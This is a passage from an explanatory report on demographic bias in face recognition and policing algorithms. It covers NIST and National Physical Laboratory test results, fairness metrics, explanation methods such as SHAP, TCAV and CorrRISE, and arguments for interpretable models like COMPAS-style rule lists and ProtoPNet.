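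Critics have faulted NIST for using overly ideal photographs. NIST replies that large differences in false matches appear even with good photographs. Poor images could increase or reduce the differences, depending on the algorithm.

Ratios can also be unreliable. Suppose a tester has 30,000 pairs of strangers from a group whose actual false match rate is one in 15,000. The tester should expect two false matches but could easily get one or four, and the group's ratio to another group would be four times as high with four as with one. NIST has over a billion pairs in total, but far fewer for a group as narrow as West African women over 65. Choosing the two groups with the most different rates out of 50 also tends to exaggerate the difference, because some of it is due to chance. The same system's false match rate for West Africans of all ages and both sexes was about 17 times that for Eastern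 Europeans. This estimate is more dependable and still shows a large bias.

Mistakes in the records can inflate ratios too. If a visa office files one person's photographs under two names, the software will correctly report a match, but NIST will count it as false. When the software itself makes very few false matches, a few such filing mistakes can make up much of the total. These mistakes may be more common in some countries than in others, and so may poor cameras or lighting.

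Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, told the Federation that in practice the company finds only about a 1.5-fold difference between racial groups. This could be accurate for one product, since NIST has found algorithms with small differences. Klare may also have compared different groups, thresholds or pictures than NIST did. But Klare gave the figure in a private conversation, without published data, and works for a company that sells the software, so the figure is weak evidence against NIST's results for the industry as a whole.

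The Federation also looked at how eight companies' results had changed over several versions of their software. The ratios for region, sex and age had all tended to fall for Toshiba, IDEMIA and Rank One Computing, and to rise for the Chinese company SenseTime. The other four had mixed results. More accurate software is therefore not always less biased, but some companies have made their software both more accurate and less biased. Klare said that NIST's tests had helped his company find differences to work on.

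### Turning many groups into one number

A buyer with 50 error rates for each of several products will want a single figure to compare. NIST publishes several. One divides the highest group's rate by the lowest. Another divides the highest rate by the geometric mean, which is the n-th root of the product of all n rates:

$$\frac{\max_i \text{FMR}_i}{\left(\text{FMR}_1 \times \text{FMR}_2 \times \dots \times \text{FMR}_n\right)^{1/n}}$$

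FMR is the false match rate. NIST also gives the Gini coefficient. The table compares three imaginary systems tested on four groups. Lower is better in every column.

| | False matches per 100,000 comparisons, by group | Highest ÷ lowest | Highest ÷ geometric mean | Gini coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System X | 0.1, 4, 4, 4 | 40 | 2.5 | 0.32 |
| System Y | 1, 1, 4, 4 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
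| System Z | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

Y is fairer than X according to both ratios, but X is fairer according to the Gini coefficient. Z gets a perfect result on all three measures even though it is worse than X and Y for every group.

NIST has known about this problem since at least 2022, when Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reported that the agency wanted a measure that would not penalise an algorithm with a near-zero error rate for one group and a low rate for another, compared with one that was less accurate for both. It found no perfect measure, but preferred the highest error rate divided by the geometric mean. Sanon's *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (2026) reports that research by the company Fime and academic partners similarly found that no single fairness metric can reliably assess demographic bias. A buyer should therefore ask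 for the error rates themselves, since a certificate that relies on one summary figure could favour System Z.

### Testing the Police National Database's software

The National Physical Laboratory's October 2025 report on the Cognitec software covers fewer people than NIST's tests, but it gives results for a product that British police were using, at thresholds they might choose. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, which the Metropolitan Police had collected in 2022 to test a different product. The volunteers were aged 12 to 76 and came from agencies for actors and extras and from the Police Cadets. Of these, 168 described themselves as White, 111 as Black, 98 as Asian and 24 as being of mixed or other ethnicity.

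Each volunteer had a custody-style portrait and several less formal pictures, including phone photographs and selfies. The reference database held about 180,000 custody photographs of other people, with about 30,000 from each of six groups (Asian, Black and White women and men). The laboratory ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's portrait in the database and 3,914 without it. If the software could not process a picture, the laboratory counted the search as returning nobody, so these failures stayed in the results.

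With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, with almost no difference between groups. Differences appeared when the laboratory applied thresholds and looked at searches for people who were not in the database. The table gives the FPIR in percent.

| Group | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 11.6 | 2.4 | 0.04 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
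| Asian | 43.7 | 18.6 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Black | 51.0 | 23.7 | 5.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| White women | 14.9 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| White men | 8.4 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Asian women | 48.0 | 20.9 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Asian men | 38.6 | 15.8 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Black women | 71.6 | 38.5 | 9.9 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Black men | 26.8 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Everyone | 32.6 | 13.1 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

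At a threshold of 0.80, the overall FPIR was 2.7%, but few people faced a rate close to that. The rate was about 0.04% for White people and 5.5% for Black people, and the 5.5% combines 9.9% for Black women with 0.4% for Black men. If the laboratory had reported results by ethnicity and by sex but not by both together, nobody could have seen how high the rate was for Black women. Among Asian volunteers, men had a higher rate than women, although that difference could be due to chance.

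In the table, absolute and relative differences also move in opposite directions. Between Black and White people, the absolute difference falls from 39 points at a threshold of 0.70 to 21 at 0.75 and 5.5 at 0.80, while the ratio rises from about 4 to 10 and then to almost 140. Depending on the measure, a police force could truthfully say that a higher threshold had greatly reduced the bias, or a critic that it had made the bias much worse. The force would have the better argument here, because a higher threshold means fewer false matches for every group.

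The ratio of 140 is unreliable. The standard error for the White volunteers is as large as their rate, which suggests that only one of the 168 had any false matches at 0.80. Without that person, the White rate would have been zero and the ratio infinite. It is much more certain that a gap exists than how large it is, since the laboratory's statistical tests gave less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a difference arising by luck. For Black women, the standard error of 2.6 percentage points implies a true rate between about 5% and 15%.

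The database held equal numbers of photographs from each of the six main groups, so the result can't be due to a surplus of Black women's photographs. The photographs themselves could still differ between groups in other ways.

A threshold of 0.90 removed the false matches in this test, but it also made the software miss more true matches. At 0.80, the software had found at least 98.6% of the volunteers in the database from each of the groups below. At 0.90, it found 97.9% of the Asian volunteers, 91.3% of the White ones and 86.9% of the Black ones, including 83.0% of the Black men. A missed match does a different kind of harm from a false match, because it may help a guilty person and frustrate an investigator.

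The laboratory calls a system equitable if results do not differ between groups, if any difference is not statistically significant, or if the difference has no real consequence for the people concerned. This definition is fairly lenient. At a threshold of 0.85, the false positive identification rate was 1.2% for Black women and 0% for White people, but 401 volunteers were too few to make the difference statistically significant.

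### Who the police search for

How often people from a group come under false suspicion in retrospective searches depends on the software, on how many of their photographs the database holds, and on whom the police are looking for. NIST combines these factors as follows:

$$\text{false positives} \approx \sum_i \sum_j p_i \times \text{FMR}_{ij} \times n_j$$

Here p is the number of searches for people from group i who are not in the database, n is the number of photographs from group j, and FMR (false match rate) is the rate at which strangers from the two groups falsely match. In NIST's example, the database has 20,000 women and 80,000 men. Women falsely match other women once in 100,000 comparisons, men falsely match other men once in 10 million, and women never match men. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is then about 20% for women and 0.8% for men, so a thousand searches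 for each sex would produce about 200 false positives for women and 8 for men.

If the police instead run 100 searches for women and 1,900 for men, they get 20 false positives for women and about 15 for men. Women's share of the false positives falls from 96% to 57%, although the software and the database haven't changed.

The National Physical Laboratory did a similar calculation for the Cognitec software at a threshold of 0.70. It counted how often the highest-ranked wrong candidate came from each of the six groups, first with equal numbers of searches for each group and then with searches in proportion to national arrest figures. The table shows the results alongside each group's share of those arrests.

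| Group | Share of wrong candidates, equal searches | Share of arrests | Share of wrong candidates, searches in proportion to arrests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asian women | 20% | 0.7% | 4% |
| Asian men | 19% | 7.2% | 27% |
| Black women | 37% | 1.0% | 9% |
| Black men | 12% | 8.6% | 16% |
| White women | 8% | 13.3% | 14% |
| White men | 4% | 69.2% | 29% |

Changing who the police search for cuts Black women's share of the wrong candidates from 37% to 9% and raises White men's from 4% to 29%. The laboratory concluded that the choice of people to search for "can have a larger effect on equitability than algorithmic bias". A test that counts errors equally for each group would not show this effect.

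But the software's bias still matters a lot in these figures. Black women account for 1% of the arrests and 9% of the wrong candidates, while White men account for 69% of the arrests and only 29% of the wrong candidates. The two effects multiply, so a police force can't dismiss one by pointing to the other. Arrests are also only a stand-in for the searches officers run.

Some police systems apply no threshold and always return a fixed number of candidates. The FPIR is then 100% for every group, so it can't reveal differences between them, but the laboratory's count of wrong candidates still can. With no threshold and equal numbers of searches for each group, the top wrong candidate was a Black woman in 20% of cases and a White man in 13%, a much smaller imbalance than at a threshold of 0.70. The outcome then depends on the officer who reviews the list, and neither the laboratory nor NIST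 tested officers.

### The groups a test leaves out

A tester can compare only the groups that somebody has recorded. NIST has no record of ethnicity for most of its photographs, so it uses country of birth and chooses countries with little recent immigration from other continents. This is reasonable, but a Black person born in London or Detroit belongs to none of the eight groups in its search test. The National Physical Laboratory asked its volunteers about their ethnicity but published no separate error rates for the 24 of mixed or other ethnicity. Its Asian category mainly covers people with Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi backgrounds, so its results for that category may not apply to Chinese or Korean people.

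The categories are rough. The classifier that Neto and colleagues trained gave some faces a low score for their labeled category, and some faces could have belonged to more than one category. An average for "Asian" faces may therefore combine people whom the software handles very differently. The Federation of American Scientists points out that nobody knows whether skin tone, facial structure or something else best distinguishes the people for whom face recognition works badly.

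More detailed categories would help, but each division leaves fewer people per group. Three ethnicities, two sexes and four age bands make 24 combinations, with about 16 volunteers each in the Cognitec test. Dividing them again by skin tone would often leave two or three in each group. NIST has enough photographs for 50 groups, but even its figures become noisy for the smallest. No test can try every combination, so a bias can remain hidden in a group that nobody thought to measure separately.

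Reporting each category separately can conceal the reason for a difference, as the results for age show. NIST finds more false matches among people over 65, but in the Cognitec test the volunteers aged 42 and over had the lowest FPIR, 0.1% at a threshold of 0.80. Both results could be right. NIST compares people with strangers of their own age, whereas only about a quarter of the Cognitec database showed people over 40, so older volunteers had fewer similar strangers to match. Alternatively, the older volunteers may have been mostly White. The laboratory did not publish age and ethnicity together, so its tables don't show which explanation is correct.

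A table of error rates also cannot identify a cause. Scores between strangers may be too high for Black women because the training data included too few of them, because of something in the photographs, or because the network relies on a feature that many of them share, such as hairstyle. Any of these could produce an FPIR of 9.9%. Each needs a different fix, and a developer who guesses wrong could spend months collecting new training photographs and get almost the same result in the next test.

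## The case for explaining what the network relies on

People who favour explanation methods would look for the cause of a high error rate directly, by finding which features of a picture raise the scores. If the cause is hairstyle, the developer can add training pictures with more varied hair. If it is bad lighting, the police might do better to fix their cameras.

When auditors can't count errors, as with many threat scores, they can still check whether people's scores rise when they put on a headscarf. Few people would accept such an increase, however accurate the detector was said to be. Auditors can run this check before anyone uses the detector, without records of past incidents.

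A network can also do well in tests for a bad reason. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a network that was meant to detect hip fractures but relied on the type of scanner. Such a network's error rate can look fine as long as the test pictures come from the same hospitals as the training pictures.

Most methods for finding such reasons are post hoc, meaning they use a separate procedure to explain the network's output after training.

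### The wolf in the snow

The best-known early success comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced an explanation method called LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 pictures, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 new pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

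The team showed people ten of the classifier's answers. The classifier had misidentified two animals, a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. More than a third of the people trusted the classifier anyway, and slightly fewer than half mentioned snow as something it might be using. Trust fell sharply once they saw explanations of the individual answers.

The experiment was small, and the researchers had planted the flaw themselves. It was persuasive because anyone can see that snow is not part of a wolf. Finding a shortcut that nobody has planted or suspected is harder, as Adebayo and colleagues later found.

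### Which parts of the picture raise the score

LIME is a form of feature attribution, which scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. When the input is a picture, an auditor can show these scores as colours over it to make an attribution map, or heat map.

The simplest kind uses the input gradient. If F(x) is the network's score for picture x, the attribution for pixel i is:

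$$a_i = \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient for a pixel measures how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. It can be misleading when the score has levelled off. Suppose a suspicion score rises from 0 to 0.8 as a hood darkens from white to mid-grey, and stays at 0.8 for anything darker. For a black hood the gradient is zero, even though the hood's darkness is the whole reason for the score.

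Integrated gradients avoid this problem by starting from a baseline picture x′, changing it gradually into the real one, and adding up the gradients along the way:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\left(x' + t(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

With a white hood as the baseline, the gradient is 1.6 for the first half of the path and zero for the second half, so the hood gets an attribution of 0.8. The attributions always add up to the difference between the two pictures' scores, but they depend on the baseline the auditor chooses. If the baseline were an all-black picture, a black hood would get no attribution, because x and x′ would be the same there.

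Both gradient methods need the network's weights, but LIME and SHAP need only its scores. They hide parts of the picture and record how the score changes, so an outsider can use them on a product whose weights are secret, as long as it accepts altered pictures.

Take a detector that flags "suspicious" customers in a shop. An auditor divides a picture of one flagged customer into the hood, the hands and the background, and covers different combinations with grey. Covering the background never changes the score. The other results are:

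| Parts left visible | Suspicion score |
| --- | --- |
| Neither hood nor hands | 0.10 |
| Hands only | 0.20 |
| Hood only | 0.50 |
| Hood and hands | 0.80 |

Covering the hood alone lowers the score by 0.60, and covering the hands alone lowers it by 0.30. Those figures add up to 0.90, but the full picture scores only 0.70 more than the blank one. The sum is too high because the hood and hands together raise the score by 0.20 more than their separate effects combined, and the auditor has counted that 0.20 twice.

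SHAP solves this by revealing the parts in every possible order and averaging what each part adds:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\left[F(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - F(P_i^R)\right]$$

Here n is the number of parts, R is one order, and P is the set of parts already visible when part i appears. The hood adds 0.40 if it appears before the hands and 0.60 if it appears after them, so its value is the average, 0.50. The hands get 0.20 and the background gets 0, for a total of 0.70. Ten parts have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so in practice the software estimates the average.

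LIME fits a simple formula to the same kind of data. It looks for the function g, a constant plus one number for each visible part, that makes this sum small:

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\left(F(z) - g(z)\right)^2$$

Each z is a version of the picture with some parts covered, and π(z) is larger for versions closer to the original. LIME also keeps the formula short by penalising it for using many parts. If every version had equal weight, the hood and hands would again get 0.50 and 0.20. Giving more weight to nearly complete pictures raises both numbers, because each part matters more when the other is visible.

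On the finished map, the hood is brightly coloured, the hands are faint and the background is blank. Clothing affects this customer's score two and a half times as much as what the hands are doing. Suppose that 60% of group B's customers wear hoods, compared with 20% of group A's, and that a hood adds about 0.50 to each wearer's score. Group B's average score will be 0.20 higher even if both groups behave identically. The hood is acting as a proxy for group membership, and the auditor has found this without knowing whether anyone stole anything.

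One picture can't establish this. The auditor would need to find the same pattern in many flagged customers, and would still need to know who wears hoods. The grey patches themselves may also affect the score. Zhang and Günther (2026) point out in *FAME* that covering part of an image with a square adds sharp edges that a network may treat as features, while blurring that part may leave much of the information in place.

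### Testing a concept by name

The map shows where the important pixels are, but not which feature in them the network responds to. The top of the picture might be important because of the hood, or because the network responds to any cloth around a face, including a headscarf.

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) lets the auditor ask about headscarves directly. The auditor collects pictures of headscarves and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network, and records the activations, which are the numbers that one of its inner layers produces. A simple classifier then finds the boundary between the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the headscarves, is the concept vector v. For each flagged picture x, the auditor calculates:

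$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

The function f gives the layer's activations, and h turns them into the suspicion score. If S(x) is positive, a small step towards "headscarf" would raise the score. The TCAV result is the share of flagged pictures for which this happens:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{flagged pictures with } S(x) > 0}{\text{all flagged pictures}}$$

If the score would rise in 170 of 200 flagged pictures, the result is 0.85. The auditor repeats the procedure with vectors made from random pictures, because some meaningless vectors will also give high results by chance.

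TCAV covers a whole class of outputs, so it is better suited to a policy question than a set of heat maps. However, it needs access to the network's inner layers, and it can test only for concepts the auditor thinks of, such as headscarves.

### Tracing a score back to the training data

A developer who finds that a detector relies on hoods will want to know where it learned this. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought to neural networks in 2017, estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular answer. The direct way to find out would be to remove the example, train the network again and measure the loss on the test picture. The formula estimates the change in that loss without retraining:

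$$\Delta L \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(x_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here z is the training example and n is the number of examples. Each gradient gives the direction to move the weights to change the loss on one picture. H is a matrix that describes how the average training loss curves as the weights change. A large positive result means the loss would go up without z, so z helped produce the answer.

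Suppose the developer ranks the training clips this way for the flagged customer, and the top 20 all show hooded shoplifters. A sensible remedy would be to add footage of people in hoods buying milk. The experiments that trained face recognition networks without one racial group used the same method, but on a quarter of the data at once.

For a network with 10 million weights, H has 100 trillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The method also requires the weights and the training data, which usually means only the supplier can use it.

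### Changing one thing at a time

A counterfactual test is the easiest kind to explain to a court. The auditor changes one attribute in a set of pictures, leaves everything else alone, and calculates the average change in the score:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[F(x_i^{\text{changed}}) - F(x_i)\right]$$

In the shop example, the auditor could replace the hood with a woollen hat of the same colour, and then with a headscarf. If the average score falls from 0.80 to 0.30 with the hat but only to 0.75 with the headscarf, the detector is reacting to cloth around the face. This is stronger evidence than a heat map because the auditor has changed the suspected cause and observed the effect. As with LIME and SHAP, the auditor needs only the detector's scores.

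It is hard to change one attribute of a face and keep everything else the same. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) argues that existing photographs can't isolate one attribute, and uses generated faces instead. But a generator often changes the lighting and pose along with the skin colour.

*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) shows how much this can matter, although it tests networks that rate the appeal of images, not security systems. The study altered only the lightness of the skin, pixel by pixel. On generated faces, the networks seemed to have a large preference, scoring −0.211 on the study's measure of asymmetry. On real photographs, they scored +0.032, a slight preference in the opposite direction. An auditor who used only generated faces would have reported a bias that real photographs did not confirm.

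### Explaining a match between two faces

Most attribution methods explain why a network assigned a picture to a class. A face recognition network instead produces an embedding for each picture, and there is a similarity score to explain only when two pictures are compared. Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification*, point out that the parts that make a face distinctive are not necessarily the parts that make it similar to another face. For example, a scar may be the most distinctive thing about a face, but it can't explain why the network matched that face to a stranger who has no scar.

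For a match, they want an explanation to mark the regions that the network treats as similar. For a non-match, it should mark the dissimilar ones. Their method, CorrRISE, works as follows:

1. Make 500 random masks, each with ten patches of 30 by 30 pixels that darken the picture by different amounts.
2. Apply each mask to the first face, leave the second face unmasked, and record the similarity score.
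3. For each pixel, calculate the correlation between its brightness in the masks and the 500 scores.
4. Repeat with the faces swapped.

In symbols, the value at pixel (i, j) is:

$$C(i,j) = \operatorname{corr}_k\left(M_k(i,j),\; s_k\right)$$

M is the mask, s is the score, and k runs over the 500 masks. If the score tends to drop when the masks darken the eyes, the correlation there is positive and the eyes count as similar. A negative correlation means the score tends to rise when a region is hidden, so that region counts as dissimilar. The method masks only one face at a time because the network can score two strangers as a match when the same mask covers both faces.

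Lu and colleagues also ran CorrRISE on a network whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, and the maps turned into nonsense. This check was useful because a method that just coloured in the middle of every face would have kept producing convincing maps.

CorrRISE doesn't need the network's weights, so it could work on a police supplier's secret software. *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (2024) extends it to database searches, with a map for every stored picture. An investigator could then see which parts of each candidate's face raised the score. *Found in Translation* (2025) adds a table of how much each area of the face contributes to the score. The study checks its maps on pictures with another person's eyes or half of another person's face pasted in, so the correct answer is known in advance.

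Zhang and Günther's method, FAME, changes the picture in up to 500 tiny steps, each chosen to lower the similarity score. The pixels that change most are those that supported the match. They tested it partly on the CCTV images in SCface. To grade the resulting maps of pixel importance, they started with an empty picture and restored its pixels, the most important first, measuring the network's accuracy as they went. With a good map, the useful pixels return early, so the average accuracy is higher. The table gives the results for their largest network, in percent, at three distances from the camera.

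| Method | Close | Medium | Far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 75.4 | 69.9 | 54.4 |
| CorrRISE | 86.8 | 80.4 | 58.8 |
| FAME | 88.2 | 82.0 | 60.2 |

FAME was slightly better than CorrRISE, but both did poorly on distant faces, which are common in street footage. This may be partly because the network itself recognises such faces badly, so there is less accuracy to restore.

Grad-CAM, an older and very popular method, did worst. It calculates importance on a coarse grid inside the network and stretches the grid over the picture, on the assumption that each cell depends only on the pixels beneath it. Zhang and Günther found this is false for deep networks. In their larger face networks, cells at the top of the grid drew on the middle of the face. A Grad-CAM map could therefore lead a developer to attribute a false match to the hairline when the nose contributed more.

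None of these experiments was a test for bias, and the people in SCface are too few and too alike to support one.

Huber, Boutros and Damer (2025), in *Frequency Matters*, did compare ethnic groups, using features that a heat map can't show. Any picture can be split into frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies carry fine detail. Huber and colleagues removed one band of frequencies from both faces in a pair and measured the change in the similarity score:

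$$h_b = \left|\,s(j,k) - s(j_b, k_b)\,\right|$$

j and k are the original pictures, and the subscript b marks the versions without that band. The team tested two existing networks and five of their own, four of them trained without one ethnic group. Leaving African faces out of the training data lowered accuracy on African pairs from 92.9% to 80.3%, much as in Kolla and Savadamuthu's earlier experiment.

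In most of the networks, low frequencies mattered more for African faces than for other groups, and high frequencies mattered more for Asian faces. The network trained without African faces relied even more on low frequencies when comparing African faces. Huber and colleagues conclude that differences in frequency use grow with bias.

Huber and colleagues' own figures make the link less clear. The network trained without Caucasian faces also relied more on low frequencies for Caucasian pairs, yet its accuracy was more equal across groups than that of the network trained on all groups. The shift may therefore reflect unfamiliar faces rather than bias itself. Removing a frequency band also produces images unlike any in the training data, which can distort the scores. The researchers leave for future work whether evening out the reliance on frequencies across groups would also even out the errors.

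### Named features inside the embedding

The newest methods look inside the embedding itself. Each of its 512 numbers mixes many properties of a face, so reading them one by one is no help. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites the embedding x as a sum of a few features from a much larger set:

$$x \approx \sum_n z_n d_n$$

Each d is a feature's direction in the embedding, and z is how strongly that feature is active. Training keeps most z values at or near zero, in the hope that each active feature will stand for one recognisable thing.

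Rot, Jutreša and colleagues (2025), in *FaceMINT*, trained sparse autoencoders on the embeddings of two face recognition networks, using about 17 million pictures. They then looked at the pictures that activated each feature most. The features they could name, none of which an engineer had specified, included "baseball caps", "Arab headdress", "young male Asians" and "bindi", the mark that some South Asian women wear on the forehead.

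The team asked 89 people to describe what the pictures for 11 of the features had in common. About 96% gave an answer that fitted "young male Asians" and 89% one that fitted "bindi", but only 17% gave one that fitted "large forehead". These were the clearer cases, because the team had excluded features that responded to very few pictures or to more than a tenth of them. Even a clear feature can be less general than its name suggests. Of the 256 pictures that activated the bindi feature most, 92 showed the same person.

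Rot and colleagues then ran a counterfactual test by removing the bindi from 62 photographs. The feature's average activation fell from 1.73 to 0.39, and the cosine similarity between the original and edited photographs averaged only 0.58. Removing glasses from 16 other photographs left a similarity of 0.88. The recognition threshold for the network with the bindi feature was 0.25, so a typical edited photograph still matched its original, but removing a small mark on the forehead had changed the embedding considerably.

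This should worry an auditor, but it doesn't yet prove a bias, because the experiment compared each woman with herself. The risk for the police is that the network will give two strangers too high a similarity score because both wear a bindi. To test for that, an auditor would add bindis to pictures of different women and check whether the scores between them rise.

With FaceMINT, a person has to look through the features and name them. Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026), in *SCOUT*, turn this around, so that the auditor types a description such as "bald person" and the software looks for a matching feature. A separate network that links pictures with text picks the 1,024 training pictures that fit the description best and the 1,024 that fit it worst. The software then gives each feature a selectivity score:

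$$S_n = r_n^{+} - r_n^{-}$$

One r value is the share of pictures fitting the description in which feature n is active, and the other is the same share for pictures that don't fit it. A feature passes if at least 80% of the 10,000 pictures that activate it most strongly fit the description. Setup takes about a day for each face recognition network, and each new concept then takes less than five minutes on one graphics card.

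The auditor can then add some of the feature to an embedding and measure the effect. Todorov and colleagues tried this on four networks. Adding "bald" could raise a separate measure of baldness by 0.92, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the embedding kept a cosine similarity of 0.91 with the original. Adding "East Asian" raised the corresponding measure by only 0.53 and lowered the similarity to 0.76. This suggests that the networks link identity much more closely to ancestry than to baldness, which fits the earlier finding that removing ethnic information often makes a network worse at recognising people.

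Even strong edits raised the share of missed matches by at most half a percentage point. But Todorov and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of pairs of strangers matched, which is far looser than the police would want. They also did not count new false matches or separate the results by group. Embeddings rebuilt from SCOUT's features had a cosine similarity of only about 0.77 to 0.83 with the originals, so a network could rely on something those features don't capture.

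Findings about one network may not hold for another. *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* (2025) measured how much embeddings change with attributes that people can recognise, and found that this sensitivity varied between models. A police force would therefore have to ask for an analysis of the product it uses.

All these methods start from a feature or a concept, but an auditor can also start from the faces that a network treats as alike. *Discovering Intersectional Bias via Directional Alignment in Face Recognition Embeddings* (Serna, 2025) describes an algorithm that begins with a few similar faces and averages their embeddings, giving each person equal weight. It adds the face closest to that average, recalculates, and continues until no remaining face is close enough. The algorithm requires data on which pictures show the same person, but no labels for race,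 sex or any other attribute.

On four face recognition networks, the algorithm formed groups that nobody had defined beforehand, including young Indian women, Indian men in turbans, and Chinese men with moustaches in black-and-white photographs. False match rates in such groups were up to four times as high as in groups based on ordinary labels. None of NIST's 50 groups is based on turbans, so its tests could not have found the group of Indian men in turbans.

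The fourfold figure probably overstates the problem. The algorithm chooses faces because their embeddings point the same way, so they will tend to have high similarity scores with one another. A fairer test would count the false matches among new photographs selected using the description "Indian men in turbans".

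## The case for replacing opaque networks with interpretable models

Explanation methods leave the opaque network in use and add a second procedure to explain its outputs. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that developers should instead build models that people can follow. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, later applied this argument to the police and courts with Brandon Garrett, a law professor there.

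Garrett and Rudin (2024), in *The Right to a Glass Box*, call a model a "glass box" if a person can see which facts went into an output and how the model combined them. Publishing a neural network's weights does not make it a glass box, because people still can't interpret them. If a company showed the reasoning behind one person's score but withheld the rest of the model, outsiders could not test the model's accuracy.

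Garrett and Rudin call it a myth that a model people can understand must be less accurate. Judges and scholars often accept black boxes because of that assumption. If Garrett and Rudin are right, a defendant loses the chance to challenge a score and the public gets no extra accuracy in return. They conclude that the government should have to justify any black box it uses in a criminal case.

### Three rules against 137 inputs

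Their main example is COMPAS, a score from 1 to 10 that some American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. COMPAS is proprietary and is not a neural network. It can use up to 137 inputs, and its owner does not disclose how it weighs them.

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, compared COMPAS with a model that fits in a few lines. It predicts that a person will be arrested again within two years if any of these is true:

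- The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior crimes.
- The person has more than three prior crimes.

For everybody else it predicts no arrest. A computer chose these rules by searching for the list that makes this quantity as small as possible:

$$\frac{\text{wrong predictions}}{\text{all predictions}} + \lambda K$$

K is the number of rules, and λ is the penalty for each one. With λ at 0.005, a fourth rule would be added only if it corrected more than 0.5% of the predictions. The search proves that no other list made from the same candidate conditions does better on the training data.

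The rule list was right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0% on records that the news organisation ProPublica collected in Florida. Both figures varied by about two points across ten test sets, so the two were about equally accurate. Both were also fairly poor predictors, wrong about a third of the time. Rudin helped write the rule list paper, but Dressel and Farid, whose work Garrett and Rudin cite, also matched the accuracy of COMPAS, using only two features.

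One theory is that this happens because the outcome is hard to predict. Whether somebody is arrested in the next two years depends on many things that no record contains. If even the best possible model could be right only about two thirds of the time, many different formulas would come close to that limit, and at least one of them is likely to be simple.

Garrett and Rudin limit their strongest claim to tabular data, meaning records with columns such as age and number of convictions. They accept that neural networks are currently the best technique for images, sound and large bodies of text, which police also use.

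### Mistakes that a reader can catch

Accuracy in a study also assumes that somebody has entered the facts correctly. New Mexico has used this checklist to score the risk that a defendant will commit a new crime before trial:

| Fact about the defendant | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Aged 22 or under at arrest | 2 |
| Had another charge pending at the time of the offence | 3 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | 1 |
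| Prior felony conviction | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
| Failures to appear in court in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for two or more |
| Earlier sentence to incarceration | 2 |

A 30-year-old with a pending charge, one misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date scores 5. If the court had dropped the pending charge before the new offence and a clerk forgot to record it, the correct score is 2. A defence lawyer who can see the scoring rules can find that mistake in a minute. If the tool is secret, the lawyer may not know that a pending charge affects the score.

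The checklist also leaves out the current charge, which may surprise a judge. A judge who can see this omission can consider the charge separately, without worrying about counting it twice.

Such mistakes are probably common, because criminal records are often poor. Virginia's sentencing commission found that the defendant's gender was missing from 45% of the cases it examined, and race from 35%. The type of drug was missing from 49% of drug cases. In Broward County, Florida, officials apparently used the wrong version of COMPAS for years, scoring people awaiting trial with a model meant for parole.

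Garrett and Rudin don't think a post hoc explanation can substitute for an interpretable model. Explanation methods often disagree with one another, and some highlight the edges in a picture whether the network got the answer right or wrong. If an explanation reproduces a model's output in 90% of cases, a defendant can't tell whether theirs is one of the other 10%. Garrett and Rudin add that explanations tend to fail on borderline cases, where people most need them.

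### A network that points to examples

Risk checklists don't help with camera footage, so for images Garrett and Rudin rely on ProtoPNet, a type of neural network introduced in *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018). ProtoPNet classifies a picture by comparing parts of it with stored parts of training pictures, called prototypes. The network might label a bird a red-bellied woodpecker because its head resembles the bright red cap of a woodpecker in the training data.

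The first layers of the network work like those of an ordinary image network and turn each small patch of the picture into a list of numbers. The network then looks for the patch z that is closest to each prototype p:

$$s_j = \max_z \log\left(\frac{\|z-p_j\|^2+1}{\|z-p_j\|^2+\varepsilon}\right)$$

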